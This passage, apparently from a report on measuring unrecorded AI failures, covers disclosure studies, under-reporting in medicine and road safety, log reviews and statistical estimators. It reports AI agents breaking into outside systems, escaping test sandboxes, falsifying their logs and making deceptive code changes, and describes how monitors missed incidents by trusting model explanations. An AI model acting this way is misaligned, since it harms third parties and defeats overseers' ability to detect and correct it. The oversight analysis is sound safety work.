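For *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) fixed their method in advance and started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026. They could match 307 of these to 21 listed companies, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for over half. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months. Only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in a filing as identifiable events, and three more appeared through a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit. For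 278 incidents, the filings contained only general warnings about that kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing related.

The few incidents that appeared had mostly cost the company money or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless taxi business. The search seems to have been reliable. For 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure, the researchers read all the relevant filings in full and found nothing they had missed.

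*Whose Risks Count?* examined whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that later occurred. The researchers sorted 9,001 incidents from three databases into 24 types of risk, and used language models, with human checks on samples, to sort 18,229 filings from 328 companies the same way. For 1,901 incidents, there were filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The company reported the incident itself in 33 cases (1.7%).

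As warnings became more common, the share of incidents whose risk type companies had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a company can list chatbot errors as a risk without mentioning any error its chatbot has made, so this drop is weak evidence that companies report incidents.

Neither study could detect a cover-up, because every incident in both samples was already public. Any failure that a company had kept quiet would be missing, so the studies cannot show how many such failures there are. Chincholikar and Chawla state that the gap they found does not mean that a company withheld information or broke a rule. Many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors in companies the size of Alphabet. Their study also did not cover company blogs, earnings calls or press releases, where some companies may have discussed their incidents. *Whose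 Risks Count?* similarly cannot distinguish an incident that cost the company nothing from one whose cost the company left out.

The closest either study comes to evidence of concealment is in *Whose Risks Count?*, which reports that Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already occurred. Describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened can mislead investors, but whether a particular passage is misleading depends on what the company knew and when. Establishing that would require an investigation of the company.

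The studies do show that a clean filing should give a decision-maker little reassurance. An earlier section used r for the probability that a failure, if it happened, would lead to a visible report. Seven of Chincholikar and Chawla's 307 incidents left any specific trace in a filing, which puts r at about 0.02. If a decision-maker thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has failed in some way, finding nothing in its maker's filings lowers that to about 19.6%. For failures that never reached the press, r is probably lower still. Private companies may have no filings to check, which is why *Whose Risks Count?* left out OpenAI, although OpenAI accounts for more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

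### Industries that counted twice

Measuring how much a record leaves out requires counting the same events again by a better method, as researchers have done in medicine and road safety.

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to national drug regulators, but most go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with more thorough counts. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

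Hospital incident reports also miss many adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care. *"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) compared three ways of finding them in 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Staff had voluntarily reported four events. An automated check of hospital data found 35. Reviewers found 354 by searching the charts for clues, such as an order for an antidote, and then reading further.

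People are much more likely to report serious road crashes than minor ones. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019*, a study for NHTSA (Blincoe et al., 2023), estimated that 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of crashes that injure someone are not reported to the police. Official counts include almost all deaths on public roads. Estimates of unreported crashes draw on telephone surveys that ask people about their crashes, reported or not.

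These gaps matter when people compare machines with humans. A driverless car company must report even fairly minor crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often tell nobody, so a simple comparison makes the machine look worse. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo correct for this by raising the human rate of injury crashes to include those that the police missed. If police records show 2.0 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and a driverless fleet reports 2.5, the fleet appears 25% worse. But if the police missed 32% of the human crashes, the true human rate is about 2.9 and the fleet is 15% better. Waymo, which did this research, benefits from the correction. A safer alternative is to compare only crashes that the police recorded for both human drivers and driverless cars, or crashes so severe that they are almost always reported.

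The same issue would arise if the pharmacy chain in the earlier example compared its prescription agent's error record with that of the clerks it replaced. The agent's mistakes would be logged, at least for thirty days, while many of the clerks' mistakes would never have been written down. Checking a random sample of prescriptions from both would be fairer.

Records can also be incomplete because legally required reports arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened a query into Tesla after finding that the company had submitted many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delay to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. Whatever the cause, anyone who looked at the data before the late reports arrived would have seen too few crashes. Mengesha and colleagues' software allows for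 delays by ignoring the latest three months of data, but that would not have been long enough for some of Tesla's reports.

### Can AI borrow these ratios?

The table uses the measured gaps to estimate how many real events occur for each recorded one, and how likely it is that none of five events would be recorded. The last column assumes that each event is recorded independently of the others.

| Event | Share missing from the record | Real events per recorded event | Chance that five events leave no record |
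|---|---|---|---|
| Road crash, injury | 32% | 1.5 | 0.3% |
| Road crash, damage only | 60% | 2.5 | 8% |
| Specific serious drug reaction | 85% | 7 | 44% |
| Any drug reaction | 94% | 17 | 73% |
| Hospital adverse event, voluntary reports | 99% | 89 | 94% |

A decision-maker who found ten recorded failures of an AI system could use this table to justify an estimate of 15 failures or 890. That range is too wide to be useful, and choosing a row because it gives a convenient answer would be worse than making no estimate. Each ratio comes from a reporting system with its own rules about who must report and what counts. Multiplying also fails when no failures are recorded, because any ratio times zero is zero.

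Knowing how the completeness of records varies with severity is more useful than any single ratio. Road safety records are more complete for worse outcomes, and something similar seems to happen with cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues found that 96% of the security incidents recorded at large financial firms in one 2026 report were confirmed data breaches, probably because firms deal with lesser incidents internally. Such a record can be a reasonable guide to serious failures but nearly useless for near misses.

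But severity makes reporting more likely only when the cause is obvious. Everyone at the scene of a fatal crash knows that a car was involved. A patient who dies of a drug reaction may seem to have died of their illness, and in the hospital studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, under-reporting remained at about 95% even for serious reactions. Likewise, if the woman imagined earlier has a stroke while taking half her blood-pressure dose, her illness may seem to be the cause. AI failures include both kinds. A company whose live database is deleted by an agent will soon notice and has good reason to ask what happened, but when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, nobody may ever trace even serious harm to it.

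So a decision-maker should ask of each type of serious failure whether a victim, doctor or investigator would naturally suspect the AI system. If so, the lack of recorded cases is real evidence that there have been few, though weaker evidence for recent months. If not, the experience with drug reactions is the better warning, and the public record should barely change the decision-maker's view, however severe the failure would be. Chincholikar and Chawla's study of securities filings cannot settle whether severity affects disclosure. It found specific or legal disclosures for two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, too few to detect even a fairly large effect.

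## Searching past logs for failures nobody noticed

Public databases and company filings contain little about failures that nobody traced to an AI system. The organisation that runs the system often has better evidence, because its logs show what the system did. A safety committee can order a search of those logs, called a retrospective review, before it decides on a release.

Anthropic's review is the best documented. It began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That day, staff found security tests in which Claude may have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all such tests. By the next day they had found three incidents. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

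A full review has seven steps. Reviewers choose which runs to search, decide what counts as a failure, search, read by hand what the search flags, search again with a different method, follow leads from outside, and record what they could not examine.

### Defining the runs to search

A run is one attempt by a system at a task, and a transcript is the log of that attempt. A review's population is the set of runs its reviewers claim to cover. A search cannot find failures in runs that the reviewers left out.

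Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a security test. This was a sensible place to start, since OpenAI's disclosure had raised that worry. Anthropic used AI agents to identify the runs with internet access, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly, but the agents missed the set that held the January incident. Staff came across this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Until then, Anthropic had dated its earliest incident to April.

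The mistake therefore seems to have been in the list of runs, and it was found because staff listed the runs again for another purpose. Reviewers can do this deliberately by comparing the testing team's list with one made from the bills for computing time, then asking about every run that appears on only one of them.

The pharmacy chain in the earlier example could do something similar by comparing its agent's logs, which go back only thirty days, with its sales records, which go back years. This would show how many of the agent's renewals no longer have a log.

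Where a failure happened can also suggest where to look next. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so anything else from that partner belongs in the search. Anthropic searched much more widely, covering the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier. These included everything from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to security, training runs, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. Its list does not mention customers' own use of Claude. Anthropic thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, but this judgement did not come from the search.

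### Deciding what counts as a failure

Reviewers should write down what counts as a failure before they search. Otherwise they will decide borderline cases one at a time, already knowing how each decision would look.

Anthropic counted cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real outsider's systems, but the total depends on the unit. The three incidents it announced in July could be reported as six runs, because four runs attacked the same company. They could also be reported as more than 15 affected systems, because in another incident a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

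The total also depends on how severe an incident must be to count. Anthropic said the wider search found nothing else as serious, but that doesn't show how many milder cases there were. Its count of four also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

In late September, Mills (2026) reported a far larger figure in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios. According to her unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The sources counted every case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts and some cases from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

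Developers run so many tests that even a low failure rate can produce a large total like this. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one adversarial test, where escaping was the only way to complete the task. The same rate over a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Tens of thousands of problematic steps are therefore consistent with four break-ins. A decision-maker should treat the larger figure as a count of cases awaiting review, some of which may be serious.

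The order in which a company reviews those cases affects what it knows at any given time. OpenAI said it was ranking cases by severity and by the type of impact on outsiders, while also examining milder abuse such as spam-like activity, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. This is a reasonable way to find the worst cases quickly, but nobody knows how severe a case is until someone has read it, so a serious failure that looks like spam may wait for months. A committee that receives an interim total should ask how many cases remain and how the company ranked them.

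### Searching, and reading what the search flags

Failures of this kind are too rare to find by reading transcripts at random. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of opening one of the six. Reading each transcript would also be slow, since the runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

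A large review starts with an automatic filter that takes little compute. AI models then read the transcripts the filter selects, and people read the ones the models flag. In Anthropic's wider search, the filter selected about one transcript in 50, and Claude read those.

AI systems that review logs tend to accept what they read as true. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which examine a model's written reasoning after a run, would have caught the three incidents from July. They would have missed the one that worries the company most, in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this too.

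Researchers from METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research had the same trouble in August, when OpenAI let them study the Hugging Face breach. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked another AI reader to check, and it suggested that the summary may have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" in a New York Times article that The Indian Express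 carried.

Asking the same model twice is therefore a poor check, especially here, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could not rule out that its AI readers had lied, though it did not notice them doing so.

Anthropic took the tool results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding reasoning. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic was studying the model's bias, not testing a search tool, but the result suggests that an AI reader should see what an agent did before it sees the agent's explanation. That would produce more false alarms, because a single result lacks context, but people can dismiss those after reading the transcript.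 They will never read a transcript that nobody flagged.

AI readers also make plainer mistakes. METR's AI readers left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took some time to notice the missing data. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody could have read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts in the six days available. AI readers are useful for finding the passages that matter, and a person should then read those passages before anyone counts a failure or clears a run.

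### Searching again by a different method

Anthropic's July search found three of the four known incidents, which is the 75% recall given earlier, but four cases are too few to support that figure. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true recall rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 19% to 99%. A search that catches 19% of failures would find at least three out of four about one time in 40, and a search that catches 99% would miss at least one of the four about one time in 25.

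Even this wide interval is based on the assumption that each failure had an independent chance of being found. Anthropic's agents missed a whole set of transcripts, so they would also have missed any other failures in it.

The wider search is more reassuring, partly because it found all four known incidents again. However, Claude was still reading transcripts of Claude models. If it tends to accept their explanations, the July search and the wider one could both have missed the same case.

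A single search method can miss failures. METR looked for agents that had falsified parts of their own logs, and an AI search of about 1,300 transcripts found 96 instances. The researchers then found several more that the search had missed, including one by the agent that had started the message board where the other agents coordinated. They therefore treat the search's figure of roughly 7% as an underestimate.

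The most useful second search starts from different evidence, such as something the agents left behind, and checks whether the transcripts account for it. METR took 100 random messages from the agents' board and searched its transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. It also learned that most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so overall it had a little over 90% of that activity.

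The pharmacy chain could do the same by choosing a few hundred patients at random and comparing the dose on each packet with the doctor's own record. This would catch the merged files even if the agent's log showed a normal renewal.

### Following leads from outside

Outsiders sometimes do the second search unasked. In early September, four researchers published findings about the German wiki that AI agents had turned into a message board. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July, which they attributed to 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The same researchers also gave the figure of about 18,000 posts quoted earlier, so even a single team's count of an event depends on the unit it uses.

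Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after a Reuters story in which unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. A reviewer who had asked staff whether anything odd had happened might have learned of the wiki without reading any logs.

A search like Anthropic's probably would not have helped much with the wiki. Anthropic looked for signs that a model had reached the internet when it should not have. The agents on the wiki were doing web research, so visiting websites was normal, and their failure was writing on the wiki. A review needs a separate search for each kind of rule that a system could break.

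Once the wiki was public, other people looked for similar activity. ITPro, citing Reuters, reported ten more websites that six independent investigators had linked to OpenAI's agents, while Fortune (2026) put the number at 12. One was a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built. At Vanderbilt University, a public page of visitor statistics showed that agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times and had left a user's access key in a log that anyone could read. The website owners had their own records, so all of this could be found without OpenAI's files. ITPro described the activity as closer to spam than hacking.

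In late July, a source told Reuters that OpenAI's own review had found more cases of agents breaching containment, according to the Israeli business site CTech. The source said that these were limited in scope and that none of the agents were believed to have left OpenAI's network. That may have been true of the cases known then. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems. Within another ten days, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government website, put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and tried to hack other sites. Chief executive Sam Altman said that the company had been slower than it would have liked and was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI,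 Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

A committee that had taken the July description as the outcome of OpenAI's review would have been badly misled by September. The counts from these reviews also measure different things:

| Count | What one unit is | What the count includes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three incidents in July, four by September | A break-in to outsiders' systems, which may span several runs | Leaves out milder cases and the UK AI Security Institute's report |
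| OpenAI: six incidents on 16 September | A case that the company chose to disclose | Leaves out earlier disclosures and anything still under review |
| Mills: tens of thousands | A step that outside evaluators would consider problematic | Includes failed attempts and deliberate provocation, at several organisations |
| Wiki researchers: 14,666 | An edit to a page | Covers one website, and could equally be one incident |

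When someone outside the review finds a failure, the reviewers can use it to test their search. If they had already found the failure, the search worked at least once. If they had not, they need to find out why, change the search and run it again over all the logs, as Anthropic did after its fourth incident.

### Letting outsiders run the review

Outside investigators don't share a developer's interest in finding few failures, but they depend on the developer for access to the evidence. OpenAI first invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood for two days at the end of July, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the data.

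OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, from 26 June, when the company says an agent first gained administrator access to an internal software store, to 13 July, the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all the transcripts came from the final week. The researchers were not asked to check whether 26 June was the right starting date.

Those dates suit an inquiry into how the agents attacked Hugging Face, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether to deploy similar agents, because important events happened before and after them. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and after 13 July they broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thinks the compromise of OpenAI's systems was probably the more important event for judging how serious the episode was. The agreed questions also left out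 whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

Anyone can spot a badly chosen search window by comparing it with the earliest and latest events known from other sources. OpenAI's technical report covered the full two months, though in less depth than METR covered the one week it studied.

A developer's choice of transcripts can mislead in the same way. On their first two visits the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection favoured agents already known to have done something wrong. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the message board. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that the team understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day.

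METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future, and that this influenced some of its decisions while drafting the report and agreeing on redactions. It stands by its conclusions and says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. Readers have to take that partly on trust, but few investigators disclose such a pressure.

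Six days is short by METR's standard. According to The Decoder, METR had estimated that a full investigation of an agent's behaviour and its causes could take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. METR's eight-week agreement with Anthropic can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. These terms are better for finding failures that Anthropic has not found itself.

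### Recording what nobody could examine

Some evidence is gone before a review begins. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the internal software store that its agents had been misusing, which erased every message they had left there. METR saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI assured the researchers that they were missing no critical steps from the preceding days, but they could not verify this. They also could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

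Surviving records may be unreliable too. By 19 July the agents had gained access that would have let them delete or edit messages on the board fairly easily, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. METR thinks tampering is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

Keeping logs does not help if nobody reads them. A legal analysis on Mondaq of Anthropic's incidents advises companies that use AI agents to decide who reviews logs, how often, and what triggers a closer look. Ezell and colleagues write that public incident reports usually omit an agent's written reasoning, and investigators need that reasoning to understand how a failure happened.

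A review should therefore end with a list of what it did not cover and why. For the pharmacy chain, the reviewers might write that they searched every renewal from June, but that the software had deleted the logs for the previous eleven months. They might add that nobody compared doses for patients whose doctors declined to share records, and that the software supplier chose the search terms. The safety committee could then ask for a new search with different terms, and ask the cooperating doctors to check doses from the missing months.

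## Estimating how many failures were missed

After a log search, a safety committee knows how many failures the reviewers found and has to estimate how many they missed. It can use statistical methods first developed to count animals, test drugs and break wartime ciphers. Each method needs different information and works only under certain conditions, which a single invented example can illustrate.

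A software company has logs of 1,000,000 runs of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code. The company counts a run as a failure if the agent changes, deletes or exposes something its task didn't permit it to touch. Reviewers searched the transcripts and confirmed 12 failures.

### Dividing by recall

If the logs contain N failures and the search finds each one with a probability equal to its recall, it will find N × recall of them on average. Turning that around gives an estimate of the total:

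estimated total = failures found ÷ recall

Measuring recall requires knowing where some of the failures are. Engineers can stage 40 runs that contain known failures, mix them into the logs and let the reviewers search as usual, without telling them which runs are staged. If the reviewers find 28 of the 40, their recall is 28/40, or 0.70. If they also find 12 real failures, the estimated total is 12/0.70, or about 17, so they probably missed about five.

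Forty planted cases give only a rough estimate of recall. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.82, which puts the total number of failures between 15 and 22. With 400 planted cases and 280 found, that range would narrow to between 16 and 18. The reviewers should divide only established failures by recall, because counting false alarms among the flagged runs would inflate the total.

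A recall figure borrowed from published research is a poor substitute for planting failures, because published figures vary widely. *Risks of ignoring uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines* (2024) collected 2,328 recall figures from 115 publications on using AI to find security weaknesses in software. The mean was 0.74, close to the coding agent's 0.70, but the figures ranged from 0.07 to 1.00. Dividing the 12 known failures by the lowest figure gives an estimated total of 171, while dividing by the highest gives 12.

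The estimate of 17 describes runs that have already happened. Even if recall were exactly 0.70, luck would affect which failures the search caught, so 12 finds could plausibly have come from any true total from 13 to 24. A prediction for the next million runs also has to allow for luck in how many failures occurred. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, under which 12 finds are compatible with a long-run average of about 6 to 21 finds per million runs. Dividing both ends by 0.70 gives roughly 9 to 30 real failures per million runs.

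Uncertainty about recall widens this range very little. A standard approximation adds the squared relative errors of the count and of the recall:

squared relative error ≈ 1/found + (1 − recall)/(recall × planted)

For the coding agent, this is 1/12 + 0.3/28, or 0.083 + 0.011 = 0.094. The square root is about 0.31, which gives a 95% range of 9 to 31 failures per million. Nearly 90% of the uncertainty comes from the small number of failures, so to improve the forecast, the company should spend its money on reviewing more runs rather than planting more cases.

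### Searching the same logs twice

Planting works only if engineers can imagine realistic failures. Two separate searches of the same logs can produce an estimate without any planted cases. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark and release one catch, then check how many animals in a second catch carry marks. If half the marked animals turn up again, the second catch probably contains about half the population.

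Suppose the company's engineers run a second search that ignores the transcripts. It compares the files that the agent changed with the files that each task allowed it to change. This file search finds 10 failures, and the transcript search had already found six of them. The transcript search's 12 failures play the part of the marked animals. The file search found six of those 12, so its recall looks like 0.5, and its 10 finds imply a total of 20:

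estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

The two searches have found 16 different failures between them, so about four should remain. The transcript search found six of the file search's 10 failures. This recall of 0.6 is consistent with the planted cases, since it lies within the interval estimated from them.

This formula tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small, and it fails when there is no overlap because it would divide by zero. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives (13 × 11)/7 − 1, or 19.4. The standard error is about 3, so the total could plausibly be as high as 25. It cannot be lower than the 16 failures already found. Mengesha and colleagues likewise never let their estimates of AI harm fall below the number of recorded cases.

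The method works only if each search is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the other search found it. Suppose the logs contain 40 failures, and in 20 of them the agent sent confidential code to an outside service. This appears in the transcripts as a routine step and changes no files, so neither search can find it. Of the other 20 failures, the transcript search finds 12 and the file search finds 10, and six are found by both. These are the same counts as before, so the formula again gives 20, which is half the true number.

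The estimate can be too low even when the searches have no shared blind spot. Suppose there are 100 failures, half obvious and half subtle, and two searches each catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each search finds 50 failures, and about 41 of these are found by both, so the estimated total is (50 × 50)/41, or about 61. The overlap is large because the same failures are easy for both searches to catch, but the formula treats it as a sign that the searches were thorough. When searches specialise in different failures, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high.

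The same problem undermines claims that a few rounds of checking are enough. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on structured work with AI tools, cites earlier research by Eick and colleagues that applied capture-recapture to software inspections with two reviewers. It argues that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects, but concedes that its formal models do not independently prove its findings. The underlying formula multiplies each pass's chance of missing a defect. For the coding agent, this gives a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that both searches miss a failure, but in the example with 40 real failures, they miss 24, or 60%.

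So a committee should usually treat a capture-recapture estimate as a minimum, especially if both searches rely on AI readers of the same kind.

### When a search finds nothing

Neither formula is any use if the searches find no failures.

Suppose the company builds a new version of its coding agent and tests it on 30,000 runs, and a quick search of the logs finds no failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−np). The usual approach is to find the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

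e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the search caught every failure, 30,000 runs with no detected failures would rule out a failure rate above 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

With imperfect recall, a run appears in the results only if it fails and the search notices, which happens with probability p × recall. Putting this in place of p gives:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/(n × recall)

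If the quick search has a recall of 0.5, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/15,000, or 2 in 10,000. The clean result is therefore compatible with as many as 2,000 failures in 10 million uses, though the new version may never fail.

The 30,000 runs are also weak evidence about whether the new version is safer than the old one. At the old rate of about 17 failures per million, 30,000 runs would contain an average of about 0.5 failures, and the search would find an average of about 0.25. The search would therefore find no failures 77% of the time even if the new version were no safer. To rule out the old rate at this recall, the company would need about 350,000 runs with no failures found.

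Repeated tests make matters worse. The 30,000 runs might consist of 3,000 tasks with 10 attempts each, and an agent that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a template for reporting tests that found no failures, which includes an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ measures how similar the attempts at one task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 10 attempts per task and ρ at 0.5, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 5,500 independent ones. Using 5,500 in the rule of three would raise the limit from 2 to 11 in 10,000. The template instead asks for an exact upper limit on the original count, with the effective sample size reported alongside, because the effective size is not a count of real trials. The limit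 of 11 in 10,000 is therefore only a rough warning, but a committee that sees only the limit of 2 in 10,000 would be too confident. The committee should also check which limit it was given, because the upper end of an exact two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, not 3/n.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

The methods so far estimate how many failures there are. A committee may worry more about a kind of failure that it has never seen, since nobody will have built a safeguard against it. Suppose the coding agent's 12 established failures fall into six kinds:

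| Kind of failure | Times found |
|---|---|
| Overwrote a colleague's unsaved work | 5 |
| Deleted test data | 2 |
| Sent unfinished code to the live product | 2 |
| Copied a password into a public log | 1 |
| Switched off a security check | 1 |
| Installed an unapproved software package | 1 |

To estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, take each of the 12 in turn and ask whether its kind appears among the other 11. The answer is no only for the three kinds that occurred exactly once. So three times in 12, the failure would have been a surprise. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

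chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ failures seen

For the coding agent it is 3/12, or 25%. A related formula, Chao's estimator, gives a rough minimum for the total number of kinds of failure. It squares the number of kinds seen once, divides that by twice the number seen twice, and adds the number of known kinds. Here that gives 3²/(2 × 2) + 6, or about eight, so at least two kinds are probably missing.

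A list of known failures can help estimate how many kinds of failure are still unknown. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how statisticians used the words that appear only rarely in Shakespeare's works to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 others that don't appear there. It also gives a formula for the simplest case, in which all kinds are equally common. If there were 20 kinds of failure, each would have a (1 − 1/20)^12, or 54%, chance of staying unseen after 12 failures, so about 11 of the 20 would be missing from the list.

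With only 12 failures, the estimate of 25% is very rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the Good-Turing estimate to study false answers, quotes a guarantee on the estimate's error. For 12 failures at 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin is too wide to rule out any value from 0 to 100%. Narrowing it to 10 percentage points would take about 2,600 failures. The typical error is smaller than this worst-case margin, but a committee should read 25% as a sign that new kinds of failure are quite likely, not as a measurement.

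The answer also depends on how reviewers sort the failures. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped its items by wording, not meaning, and notes that this inflates the estimate because two phrasings of the same thing count as separate items. If the coding agent's reviewers split the five overwriting cases by type of file, eight kinds would have occurred once, the estimate would rise to 67%, and Chao's formula would give 26 kinds. If they merged the password, the security check and the software package into one kind called "broke a security rule", no kind would have occurred only once and the estimate would fall to zero. Reviewers should settle on the categories before they count, ideally with one category per safeguard.

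A committee might also want to know about situations that testers saw too few times to trust the results. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing idea to cover these. It estimates how much of a system's real use falls into situations with fewer than some minimum number of test examples, including those with none.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) audited a sample of about 700,000 items from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times, and that no more than 10 new kinds existed. A kind that made up 1 in 35,000 items would appear 20 times in such a sample on average, and the chance that it would appear fewer than 10 times is 0.5%. With 10 such kinds, the chance that at least one would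 appear fewer than 10 times is at most 5%. They therefore had grounds to rule out new kinds more common than 1 in 35,000.

This argument is sound if the audit notices everything that appears 10 times. The evidence that it does is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. It consists of one earlier behaviour that the audit would have caught, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. If the audit noticed only half of the occurrences and still needed to notice 10, the limit would double to 1 in 17,500. Even at the published limit, a new kind of misbehaviour could occur nearly 300 times in 10 million conversations.

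### Rare failures at large scale

Developers test models on thousands of prompts and then release them to people who send billions. If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly produce none, but a million prompts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what would happen in a large deployment from a much smaller test. A model's answers vary, so they measured how likely each prompt was to produce the bad behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability and a few have a much larger one. The largest value in a sample grows as the sample grows, and the researchers found that it grows in a fairly regular way. Their method has four steps:

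1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the 10 highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest score among n prompts.

Tests of this method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with four of Anthropic's models and as many as 90,000 prompts. Forecasts of how risky the worst prompt in a large set would be, based on 100 to 1,000 prompts, were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk across 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical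 model.

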